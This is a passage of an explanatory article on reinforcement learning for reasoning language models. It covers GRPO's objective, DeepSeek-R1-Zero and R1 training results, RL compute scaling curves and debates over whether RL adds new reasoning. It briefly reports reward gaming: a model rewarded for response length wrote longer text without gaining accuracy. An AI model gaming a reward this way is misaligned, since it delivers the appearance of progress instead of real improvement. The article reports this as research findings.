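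Many developers therefore filter their groups. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, only trains on groups with at least one correct and one wrong rollout, a condition that *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) includes in its objective. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) got better final performance when they left out groups whose rollouts were all correct or all wrong. It also helped to permanently drop problems once the model solved them at least 90% of the time.

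### The full objective

The advantage says which way to push. The complete GRPO objective, which training tries to maximise, also limits how far each push can go. In the form that *DeepSeekMath* gives, it is

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σ_i (1/L_i) Σ_t { min(ρ_it · A_i, clip(ρ_it, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i) − β · D_it } ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The parameters in training |
| E | The average over problems and their groups of rollouts |
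| G | The number of rollouts per problem, 16 for R1-Zero |
| L_i | The length of rollout i in tokens |
| ρ_it | The probability that the current model gives to token t of rollout i, divided by the probability it had when the model wrote the rollout |
| A_i | The advantage of rollout i, the same for all its tokens |
| ε | The width of the range outside which clipping applies |
| D_it | A measure of how far the current model has moved from a reference copy |
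| β | The weight of that penalty, 0.001 for R1-Zero |

Before the first update of a round, every ratio ρ is 1. By the sixteenth, the model differs from the one that wrote the rollouts, and the ratio corrects for the difference. The clip removes the incentive to keep changing a token's probability once it has moved far enough in the intended direction. With ε = 0.2, the incentive to raise the probability of a token in a correct rollout ends once that probability has grown by a fifth. In R1's first RL stage, Guo and colleagues set ε to 10, which lets the probability grow to eleven times its original value, and they warn that low values can prevent the model from learning from many tokens.

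The penalty D is zero when the model and the reference copy match and positive otherwise. DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the model's change without keeping it close to its starting point.

GRPO's predecessor, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), gets its baseline from a second model, usually of similar size, that predicts the final reward from each partial rollout. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) explains that such predictions are hard for long chains because the model being trained may later revise or contradict what it wrote early on. In DeepSeek's comparison on MATH, PPO at its usual setting did considerably worse than GRPO but came close after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantage is that it saves the memory, computation and tuning that the second model needs.

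### Why the chains grow

Every token of a rollout gets the same advantage, including the mistakes in a rollout that ends correctly. A single group of rollouts therefore gives very noisy information about which steps helped. Over many groups, the updates favour whatever appears more often in correct rollouts than in wrong ones.

Suppose that in the earlier group with 4 correct rollouts, 8 of the 16 check their work. Of these, 3 are correct, compared with 1 of the 8 that don't check. The advantages of the checking rollouts add up to 3 × 1.73 − 5 × 0.58, or about +2.3, and those of the others add up to about −2.3. Training on this group makes checking more likely, even though most of the rollouts that checked were wrong. Checking takes extra tokens, so the next chains tend to be longer. The same goes for backtracking or trying a second method. When all 16 rollouts solve an easy problem, the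 advantages are zero and nothing pushes the model towards shorter chains.

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to think longer even if longer responses aren't more accurate on average. *DeepCompress* (2025) found that shorter responses did better at pass@1, but longer ones usually matched or beat them at pass@k. Long responses can therefore succeed on problems where most attempts fail, and a single success among 16 attempts gets an advantage of +3.87.

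In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025), directly rewarding longer responses made them much longer, but accuracy stayed about the same. A model can earn such a reward by writing more text of any kind.

### What R1-Zero's training produced

R1-Zero's pass@1 on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its accuracy with majority voting reached 86.7%. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the first version of the *DeepSeek-R1* preprint, from January 2025, gave 71.0% for pass@1 and the same 86.7% for majority voting. The Nature article and the revised preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), both give 77.9% for pass@1.

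The gains were largest on hard problems. In the revised preprint's breakdown of MATH by difficulty, accuracy on the three easiest levels quickly reached 90% to 95% and stayed there. Accuracy rose from about 78% to 95% on level 4, and from about 55% to 90% on level 5, the hardest.

R1-Zero's average response length on the training problems rose steadily. Both length and accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. For *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) later ran the base model and R1-Zero on the same 500 MATH questions. Correct responses averaged 621 characters for the base model and 4,965 for R1-Zero, while incorrect ones averaged 1,039 and 8,206.

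The model also corrected itself more. In DeepSeek's best-known example, an intermediate version stops partway through solving an equation with nested square roots, writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and starts again from the original equation. DeepSeek counted ten words that often signal reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found 5 to 7 times as many as at the start of training. But the responses also got longer, and if they grew about eightfold, as they did on the MATH questions, these words may not have become more frequent per page. The word "wait" is better evidence of a change in behavior. It was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000, around when DeepSeek doubled the length limit.

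### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and it had been trained only on reasoning tasks. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it in four stages, with intermediate versions called Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. The scores are percentages.

| Model | Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | IF-Eval (following instructions) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (user preference) |
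|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL only | 77.9 | 75.8 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 Dev1 | Copying a few thousand readable, conversational chains | 59.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1 Dev2 | RL on reasoning, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 Dev3 | Copying selected model outputs and general examples | 78.1 | 71.2 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | RL on reasoning and general requests | 79.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

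The readable examples made the model better at following instructions but left its AIME score 19 points below R1-Zero's, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small size of that dataset. The next RL stage recovered most of the loss. The finished R1 beat R1-Zero by only two points on the AIME and still scored lower on GPQA Diamond. On a Chinese mathematics olympiad, R1-Zero scored 88.1% and R1 78.8%. R1 mainly added readable text and better behaviour on ordinary requests.

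Answers to ordinary requests can't be checked exactly, so DeepSeek scored them with learned reward models in the last stage, but only for the final 400 of its 1,700 steps. In the revised preprint, training longer on a helpfulness reward model raised the reward but lowered performance on programming contests.

For smaller models, copying R1's outputs worked better than RL. In the first preprint, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6% on the AIME, while a model of the same size trained with large-scale RL scored 47.0%.

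### How much of the growth is an artefact

Liu and colleagues objected that some of the growth in length comes from the factor 1/L_i in the GRPO objective, which divides a rollout's advantage by its number of tokens. If a wrong rollout has an advantage of −0.58, each token gets a push of −0.00058 when the rollout has 1,000 tokens, but only a tenth of that when it has 10,000. Long wrong answers therefore get a weaker penalty per token than short ones. Among correct answers, short ones get a stronger push per token.

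They also criticised dividing the advantages by the standard deviation, which multiplies them by 2 when half of the rollouts are correct and by about 4 when 1 or 15 of the 16 are. This gives extra weight to problems that are very easy or very hard for the model.

Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH questions with each method. In both runs, responses got longer as the reward rose. With GRPO, they kept getting longer after the reward started to level off. Dr. GRPO limited this growth, and its wrong answers were much shorter. Accuracy was similar. This suggests that the bias causes the excess growth late in training but not the whole increase.

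It is less clear how much this bias affected R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues give an objective that compares the probabilities of whole rollouts and has no 1/L_i, while the earlier *DeepSeekMath* version includes it. The bias also favours short correct answers, yet correct responses grew about eightfold. This doesn't rule out an effect. A model cannot predict which of its answers will be wrong, so training that lengthens wrong answers could lengthen correct ones too.

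Liu and colleagues found the same length bias in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, so the problem was not specific to GRPO. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL training, presents Dr. GRPO as one of the repairs. Khatri and colleagues found that performance differed little whether they divided by each group's standard deviation, divided by the whole batch's, or did not divide at all.

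RL can also raise accuracy without very long chains of thought. Liu and colleagues used Dr. GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 27 hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips. Its AIME score rose from 16.7% to 43.3% with a limit of 3,000 tokens per answer.

Their second objection was that self-checking doesn't begin with RL. On the MATH questions, DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote things like "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" before any RL. A likely source is the base model's pretraining data. According to the revised preprint, it contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages held answers written by OpenAI's models. It makes sense that RL needs the habit to exist in some form, because an update can only favour text that the model has sampled. Researchers still dispute whether RL can take a model beyond what its base version could already do.

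Self-checking didn't always go with better answers either. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 R1-Zero responses to each of a set of questions on which the model sometimes reflected. On nearly half of the questions, the responses with self-reflection were no more accurate than those without. The comparison may understate the benefit of reflection, since a model may reflect more often when its solution has already gone wrong.

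The measured gain from RL also depends on the starting score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 0.0% on five mathematics benchmarks with R1's prompt template and 38.2% without a template. A gain measured from 0.0% would include the recovery of ability that the template had suppressed.

The same kind of training also lengthens responses from base models other than the one DeepSeek used. In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), it increased both accuracy and response length across a range of open models. DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses grew from about 300 tokens to over 1,200 in 80 iterations, and its performance more than tripled.

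### Where the compute and the time go

Reinforcement learning does much less arithmetic per hour of chip time than pretraining. With 512 problems, 16 rollouts per problem and an assumed average of 10,000 tokens per rollout, one round of R1-Zero's training would produce about 82 million tokens. All 650 rounds would produce 53 billion, against the 14.8 trillion tokens of the base model's pretraining. At 2N FLOPs per token for generation and 6N for learning, that is about 0.5% of the pretraining arithmetic. Yet the run occupied 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours, or 18 minutes per round, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the compute for pretraining. If the average rollout were shorter than 10,000 tokens, the gap between the two percentages would be wider.

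Long rollouts slow training mainly because they take so long to generate. The training software can process all the tokens of a finished rollout in parallel, but the model has to write them one at a time, and each round waits for its longest rollouts. *TAILROLL* (2026) tested a 14-billion-parameter model with a cap of 16,384 tokens, and generation took 1,946 of the 3,135 seconds in an average step. A tenth of the rollouts ran to about 15,800 tokens or more. With the cap halved, a step took 976 seconds.

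*DORA* (2026) argues that the slowest rollouts carry the most information for training, although discarding them would save time. Some systems postpone slow rollouts instead of discarding them. *DARTS* (2026) describes one that starts more problems than it needs, trains on those that finish first and queues the rest for a later batch. Another system cuts long rollouts off and resumes them in the next round.

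Asynchronous generation removes most of the waiting. In the version that Khatri and colleagues use, some chips only write rollouts and others only train. After each update, the training chips send the new parameters to the writing chips, which continue their half-finished rollouts, so a single rollout can come from several versions of the model. This method reached about the same final performance as a more conventional one that generates a whole batch at a time, but it used much less compute because the chips were idle less often.

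The drawback is that the model trains on text that its older versions wrote. The ratio ρ corrects for some of this, but *DARTS* warns that stale rollouts can destabilize training and make the model worse. Khatri and colleagues therefore made the training chips wait whenever they got too many updates ahead, and a limit of eight worked best.

GRPO can't compute a group's average until the group's slowest rollout has finished. DeepSeek built a system that started a new problem each time a group finished, but a few long rollouts easily stalled it. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company now uses asynchronous generation for nearly all its RL tasks. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one rollout per problem instead of a group, which requires a different baseline.

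### What a length cap prevents

Developers cap the length of rollouts to keep rounds short, but the cap also affects what the model can learn. A rollout that reaches the cap without an answer gets no accuracy reward. If another rollout in the group succeeds, the unfinished one usually gets a negative advantage, even if its reasoning was sound and nearly complete. The update then makes all of that reasoning less likely. A reasoning method that always needs more tokens than the cap allows can never get a positive advantage through a correct answer.

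A rising average length can hide this problem. For most models in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, fewer than 5% of responses hit the length cap as training went on. Mistral-7B's responses hit it much more often, and the length of its finished responses fluctuated widely, so the growth in response length did not reflect better reasoning.

Khatri and colleagues force the model to answer when it reaches the token limit, as s1's budget forcing did, so the rollout can still earn a reward for what it has worked out. When they raised the limit from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000, the model improved more slowly at first but overtook the one with the shorter limit after enough training compute.

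## What more reinforcement learning compute buys

OpenAI's chart of o1's accuracy against RL compute showed a straight line, but not where it would bend. In October 2025, Khatri and colleagues published the first large systematic study of what happens as RL training continues. The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) on Nvidia GB200s. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems under many versions of RL and fitted the same kind of curve to every run.

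### A curve with a ceiling

The curve gives the pass rate R after an amount of training compute C:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never reaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. A larger B makes the curve steeper, so most of the gain falls within a narrower range of compute. The curve is S-shaped when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis. Khatri and colleagues measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems held out of training, with 16 attempts at each.

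One of their runs had a limit of about 14,000 tokens per rollout, and another had a limit of 32,000. The fits gave A = 0.610, B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542 GPU-hours for the shorter limit, and A = 0.645, B = 1.89 and C_mid = 11,272 GPU-hours for the longer one. This example assumes that both runs start at a pass rate of 25%. After 8,000 GPU-hours, (2,542/8,000)^1.92 is 0.11, so the run with the shorter limit has made 1/1.11, or 90%, of its total gain. Its pass rate is 0.25 + (0.610 − 0.25) × 0.90, or 57%.

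| GPU-hours | Shorter limit | Longer limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 39% | 26% |
| 4,000 | 50% | 30% |
| 8,000 | 57% | 39% |
| 16,000 | 60% | 51% |
| 32,000 | 61% | 60% |
| 64,000 | 61% | 63% |

The shorter limit is far ahead after 8,000 GPU-hours, but the longer one is the better choice for a run of 64,000. A developer could anticipate this from the fitted ceilings, which also show how quickly returns can fall. Well past the midpoint, each doubling of compute divides the remaining distance to the ceiling by about 2^B, which is nearly four here.

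Pretraining researchers usually fit a power law, R = A − D/C^B, which the S-curve also approaches at high compute. Khatri and colleagues found the power law unreliable for RL. In their longest run, it predicted a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, but 0.74 when fitted between 5,000 and 50,000. The S-curve predicted 0.645 both times, and the run leveled off near 0.65. They usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits because the pass rate rises quickly at first and only later follows the curve.

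That longest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours, and its second half closely followed the curve fitted to the first. This was an easier test than the run's length suggests, because by the fitted curve the model had already made 93% of its total gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% after 100,000. The result did count against the power law, under which the model would have kept improving. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours matched the results up to 45,000, a proportionally longer extrapolation.

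### What raised the ceiling

In the early experiments, two changes raised the ceiling a great deal. One was to the loss, the formula that turns advantages into an update. In GRPO and DAPO, clipping stops a token from contributing once its probability has moved far enough. A newer loss called CISPO caps the token's weight instead, so every token keeps contributing. CISPO reached a much higher ceiling than DAPO, as did GSPO, which compares the probabilities of whole rollouts.

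The other change was higher numerical precision. The chips that generate rollouts run different software from the chips that train on them, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. These errors distort the ratio ρ, which is supposed to measure only how much the model has changed. When Khatri and colleagues computed the model's last layer in 32-bit precision during both generation and training, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

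Other choices mainly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling. These included how to average the loss over tokens and rollouts, how to scale the advantages, and which problems to keep in training. The same was mostly true of asynchronous generation.

Khatri and colleagues combined the best settings into a recipe they call ScaleRL, then undid one choice at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours, or about eight days on 80 chips. The ceilings were now all within about 0.02 of each other, no more than the difference between repeated runs of the same recipe. Going back to DAPO's loss lowered the steepness B from 2.01 to 1.77 but hardly changed the ceiling. Even the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped Scout.

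So the nine-point gain from the precision fix doesn't hold in general. The fix repaired a serious fault in a weak recipe, but in a good recipe the other parts apparently make up for its absence. The early ceilings are also less certain, because those comparisons ran for only 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. The baseline became unstable soon after, when more than 10% of its rollouts were hitting the length limit.

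Three larger changes raised the ceiling even with the full recipe in place. Increasing the batch size from 768 to 2,048 raised it from 0.610 to 0.645, as did the longer token limit. Scout, the larger model, reached 0.710 and passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Much of the apparent limit of reinforcement learning may therefore come from the model and the settings.

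### Straight lines over shorter ranges

Several research groups in 2026 used a simpler law with no ceiling, the same kind of straight line as on o1's charts:

R(C) = R_ref + b · log₁₀(C/C_ref)

R_ref is the pass rate at a reference amount of compute, C_ref, and b is again the slope. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes growth of this form in both pass@1 and pass@16 on the model's training problems, and smooth gains on problems it had not trained on. Meta plots these results against training steps. If rollouts get longer during training, later steps use more compute than earlier ones, so a line that is straight when plotted against steps may not be as straight when plotted against compute.

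The two laws are compatible over a limited range, because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the straight line as a local approximation to the S-curve. It uses the line because most of its runs ended before levelling off, and such runs don't give a reliable estimate of the ceiling.

They also measured how much the slope depends on pretraining. They pretrained small language models on human chess games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then used RL on chess puzzles. Models pretrained on more games improved faster under RL, and the slope grew about linearly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. A one-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same tendency. When the total compute budget was small, it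 was best to spend nearly all of it on pretraining, but the best share for RL grew with the budget. For the smallest chess model they tested this way, that share rose from 5% to 32%.

A straight-line trend can continue for much longer when the score has no maximum. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which studies RL outside language models, measured agents by Elo, the rating system used in chess. Elo rose in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, and the fit could predict results at up to 100 times as much compute.

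### How far ahead the laws can predict

Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested both laws on the same runs in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026). They used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model that had only been pretrained. One version trained on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on those plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps and continued training to step 350, by which point each run had used nearly twice as many GPU-hours as at step 200.

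Over the first 200 steps, the two laws were often nearly indistinguishable, so the fits at that point could not show which law would do better in which run. After that, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line. The mixed run began to level off, and the S-curve predicted its average score better, while the straight line increasingly overestimated it.

Both laws predicted mathematics scores well over this range but were less accurate on coding and planning, where scores moved more erratically during training. Khatri and colleagues had mostly tested prediction on problems from the same collection as the training data, where scores are easier to predict. Even in their study, runs with small batches stopped improving on other tests while the pass rate on held-out problems from that collection kept rising.

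The fitted ceilings were much less reliable than the short-term predictions. The fits matched the observed part of the curve well enough, but they gave almost no information about where it would level off. For the mixed run on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, Cheng and colleagues got a ceiling of 48.5% when they measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they counted steps. The model was at 36.7% after 200 steps, so it could improve by about 12 points or only about 1, depending on the fit. For the run on mathematics alone, the fitted LiveCodeBench ceiling was 100%, with a midpoint beyond a million GPU-hours.

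Cheng and colleagues also worked out why curves of this shape should appear. In a simplified model with one training problem, let u be the probability that the model chooses a strategy that works. Late in training, with only a negligible penalty for changing the model, u grows at the rate

du/dC = k · [u(1 − u)]²

where k is a constant. Learning is slow when u is near 0, because there are few successes to reinforce, and slow again near 1, because there are few failures to contrast them with. At u = 0.1 it goes about an eighth as fast as at 0.5, and at u = 0.01 about 1/640 as fast. Over a moderate range of u, both the S-curve and the straight line approximate the solution to within a few percentage points. A close fit to either law is therefore weak evidence that the law will hold much further out.

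### Ord's case that RL scales poorly

Even a reliable curve for RL would not show whether RL is the best use of the compute. In November 2025, Ord argued that adding RL compute improves performance much less than adding test-time compute does, and that most of the improvement depends on longer answers, which take more compute every time the model is used.

In o1's two charts, 100 times as much compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80% at test time, but only from about 33% to 66% in RL training. Ord reasons that because the RL slope is about half as steep, RL needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same gain. Going from 20% to 80% would therefore take 10,000 times as much RL compute. By the same rule, ten times as much RL compute gives the same gain as about three times as many tokens at test time, since √10 is about 3.2.

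The figure of 10,000 is rounded, but the unrounded estimates are also far above 100. At 33 points for each hundredfold increase, a gain of 60 points takes a factor of about 4,300. A chart from the launch of o3, OpenAI's next major reasoning model, shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in RL compute. At that rate, a gain of 60 points takes a factor of about 7,400.

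The claim that most of a reasoning model's gain comes from longer chains of thought rests on a comparison of two models. Anthropic probably built Claude Sonnet 3.7, its first reasoning model, from the non-reasoning model that users call Claude Sonnet 3.6. At the same number of tokens, the older model's accuracy was only slightly below the newer one's trend. The rest of the improvement came with the much longer chains that RL had taught the newer model to use productively.

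Longer reasoning chains raise the cost of every answer, and leading developers already spent more on running their models than on training them, according to Ord. RL added little to the cost of training at first, but it becomes expensive once it uses about as much compute as pretraining. Ord concludes that further progress by this route will mostly require more reasoning tokens, and so higher costs per answer.

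### How well the argument holds

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this, including that extra test-time compute often looks more efficient than extra RL on tasks a model can already solve. But it disputes the numbers, because the slopes come from a few points on charts without proper axis labels, and a better algorithm can change them. In the comparison by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL's slope was more than twice that of a standard GRPO recipe, though at much lower compute than o1's. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of the cost of training.

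Ord checked the rule against later models. o3 had about ten times as much RL training as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens for the same accuracy, as the rule predicts. But o3 may also differ from o1 in its pretraining, data and other training, and public charts cannot separate these effects. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3. OpenAI had not published how much RL training GPT-5 had, and Ord inferred another tenfold increase from the pattern, so GPT-5 illustrates the rule but does not test it.

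The o1 charts also may not separate the effect of RL compute from that of test-time compute. Chains of thought usually get longer during RL, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's did, and OpenAI did not say how long o1's were at each point on its RL chart. If they grew, extra test-time compute caused part of the rise on that chart, and RL at a fixed length would help even less than Ord estimates.

Longer chains of thought might also explain why the slope is so shallow. If rollout length grows in proportion to the number of training steps so far, total tokens grow as the square of the number of steps, so 100 times as much compute allows only 10 times as many steps. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of steps, the growth in length alone halves the slope. Capping the length would avoid this, but Khatri and colleagues found a lower ceiling with the shorter limit.

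The higher cost per answer may not last either. Distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, as DeepSeek did with R1's, gives later users similar answers for less. Developers can also train models to reason more briefly. Epoch AI reports that in April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to solve the same share. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold per year.

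Epoch AI very roughly estimates the general trend at five to ten times per year, somewhat faster than the four times per year Ord assumed in the earlier essay on o1-style charts. It also says that heavily distilled models tend to be brittle and may do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

Developers can partly control whether RL lengthens a model's chains of thought, and can use some of their RL compute to shorten them. When Meta trained Muse Spark, it rewarded correct answers but penalized thinking time. On the AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved again as its solutions lengthened.

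Comparing slopes also leaves out tasks that a model fails however long it runs. Epoch AI points out that more RL has made some of these tasks possible, including many of the long software tasks that the evaluator METR uses. No amount of test-time compute could have replaced the training on these tasks, even if the trained model also has to write a lot to finish them. Ord's claim that RL improves models largely through longer chains therefore has better support than the factor of 10,000.

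### New reasoning or more frequent reasoning

Researchers disagree about whether RL makes new tasks possible. RL may teach a model new ways of reasoning, or it may only make the model use more often what it could already do. They try to tell these apart with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If RL only makes good attempts more frequent, the original model should catch up given enough attempts.

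Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared RL-trained models with their base models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The RL-trained models did better with one or a few attempts per problem, but the base models matched or beat them when both had many attempts. They concluded that RL mainly strengthens reasoning patterns the base model already has.

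RL can improve a model at k = 1 and make it worse at large k. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves one 30% of the time and the other 0.5% of the time. RL raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to 0.01%, so average pass@1 goes from 15% to 45%. With 1,024 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, but the trained model has only a 10% chance of solving the second, so its average pass@1,024 is 55%.

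*ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu, Diao and colleagues, gave contrary evidence. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps, or 16,000 GPU-hours, with several measures to keep training stable. They reported that the model found solution strategies beyond those of its base model. Coverage improved most where the base model had solved few problems.

Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in the same model. They sampled 1,024 attempts per problem from Qwen3-14B-Base before and after RL on mathematics.

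| Benchmark | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1,024 before | Pass@1,024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% | 25.8% | 63.1% | 63.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 36.7% | 46.0% | 100.0% | 97.5% |
| BoxNet | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

In mathematics, coverage with 1,024 attempts usually fell, both for this model and for Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. The large exception was BoxNet, a task from the Reasoning Gym collection that the base model rarely solved. Gemma's coverage on BoxNet also rose, from 16% to 30%, although its pass@1 fell. Qwen's coverage on BoxNet reached 67% when its training data included code.

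Some of these differences are too small to be strong evidence. On each AIME set, the change in coverage comes from two problems. On the 2024 set, the base model had solved one of the two lost problems three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once, so another sample could easily have given a different result. On GPQA, which is multiple-choice, the base model could reach perfect coverage by guessing. BoxNet is better evidence, because the trained model was well ahead at every number of attempts from 1 to 1,024.

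Programming problems also give clearer cases, because guessing won't pass a thorough set of tests. One CodeContests problem asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs of numbers in a long list. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and one of its correct programs sorted the list first, which makes the calculation fast. After RL on mathematics and code, none of 1,024 attempts succeeded, because every program was too slow. On another problem, about switching on lamps, the number of correct attempts rose from 0 to 74. Overall, the model trained on both mathematics and code failed 22 problems that the base model had solved and solved 12 new ones.

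### Choosing a strategy

Cheng and colleagues explain these gains and losses by treating an answer as two decisions. The model first chooses a strategy z, such as algebra or a search through all cases, and then carries it out. RL makes the model prefer strategies that worked on the training problems, and the preference carries over to other problems that the model represents in a similar way. With a single training problem x, the probability of choosing strategy z on a new problem x′ becomes

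π_t(z|x′) ∝ π₀(z|x′) · [π_t(z|x) / π₀(z|x)]^c

Here π₀ is the model before training, π_t is the model after t units of training, and c measures how much the two problems overlap in the model's internal representation.

Suppose c is 0.5 and the model is equally likely to try algebra or a search on the new problem. If training multiplies the odds of algebra by 9 on the training problem, it multiplies them by 9^0.5 = 3 on the new one, so the model chooses algebra there 75% of the time. This helps if algebra works on the new problem. If only a search works, the chance of choosing it drops from 50% to 25%, and with further training it can become too small to show up in 1,024 attempts. Coverage with N attempts depends most on problems with a success rate of around 1/N, so coverage on a benchmark can rise or fall even when the average success rate rises.

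The same explanation applies to skills outside the training data. RL on mathematics raised Qwen's score on MATH500 by 12 points, but its score on ToolUse, a test of issuing commands in a required format, fell from 30.9% to 22.7%. In one case, the base model made the single correct call and stopped. The trained model made the same call, then invented further exchanges with the tool and repeated the call, which made the answer wrong.

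Cheng and colleagues looked for such shifts directly by having a language model sort answers to 240 questions by strategy, with 16 answers per question from each version of Qwen. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL on mathematics, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy found in none of the base model's 16. On one programming question, all the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used a much faster binary search.

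A strategy that is missing from 16 answers may still exist in the base model. If the model uses it in 4% of answers, a set of 16 will miss it about half the time. In the mathematical account, RL can raise coverage by making rare strategies more common, without creating new ones. But the account is based on a fixed set of strategies, so it cannot rule out that RL sometimes creates new ones.

In chess, Shen and colleagues could check every move against the known solution. On easy puzzles, RL mostly made the model choose correct moves that it already preferred. On hard puzzles, it led the model to correct moves that it had almost never chosen before, but it also made some wrong moves more likely. Pass@1 rose throughout, while pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models, and more pretraining often raised pass@16 more than using the same compute for RL.

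"Nearly absent" covers a wide range, because a language model gives almost every possible text at least a tiny probability. If a solution appears once in a million attempts, the model can technically already produce it, but a user would need about 700,000 attempts for an even chance of seeing it, plus a way to recognise it. If RL raises the rate to one in ten, seven attempts are enough. For a user who can't run hundreds of thousands of attempts, the model can now solve a problem that it couldn't in practice solve before.

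## Where longer thinking stops helping

Reinforcement learning teaches a model to use longer chains of thought well, but more thinking doesn't raise accuracy indefinitely. Accuracy levels off when the model already solves the task, or when it lacks information that reasoning can't supply. It falls when the model replaces right answers with wrong ones as it keeps thinking. It can also level off or fall once a chain gets longer than any the model wrote in training.

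### Four causes and a case of each

In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6-sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, ten times on each of the 30 problems in the 2026 AIME. It answered 96.7% correctly at low effort and 99.7% at high effort. That left only one wrong answer in 300, so the next level, "xhigh", had almost no room to improve and also scored 99.7%.

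Longer thinking can't add facts that are missing from a model's parameters, such as the year a minor bridge opened. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without search or other tools. For most of them, more thinking did not consistently raise accuracy or reduce the number of invented facts, and GPT-5 mini invented more when it thought longer.

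Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* that models sometimes abandon right answers to very easy questions. A typical question is how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, with irrelevant statements about probabilities added. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these questions right without reasoning, but only 85% to 90% when it reasoned at length. In their reasoning, models often considered the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant statements.

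In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested several open reasoning models on the 2025 AIME with up to 32,000 tokens, about 1.5 to 2 times their training limits. They found almost no gain from 16,000 tokens to 32,000, which may be partly because most chains had already ended by 16,000. Other chains continue and get worse. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes accuracy that first rises with length and then drops as the output becomes repetitive.

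### Inverse scaling, then and now

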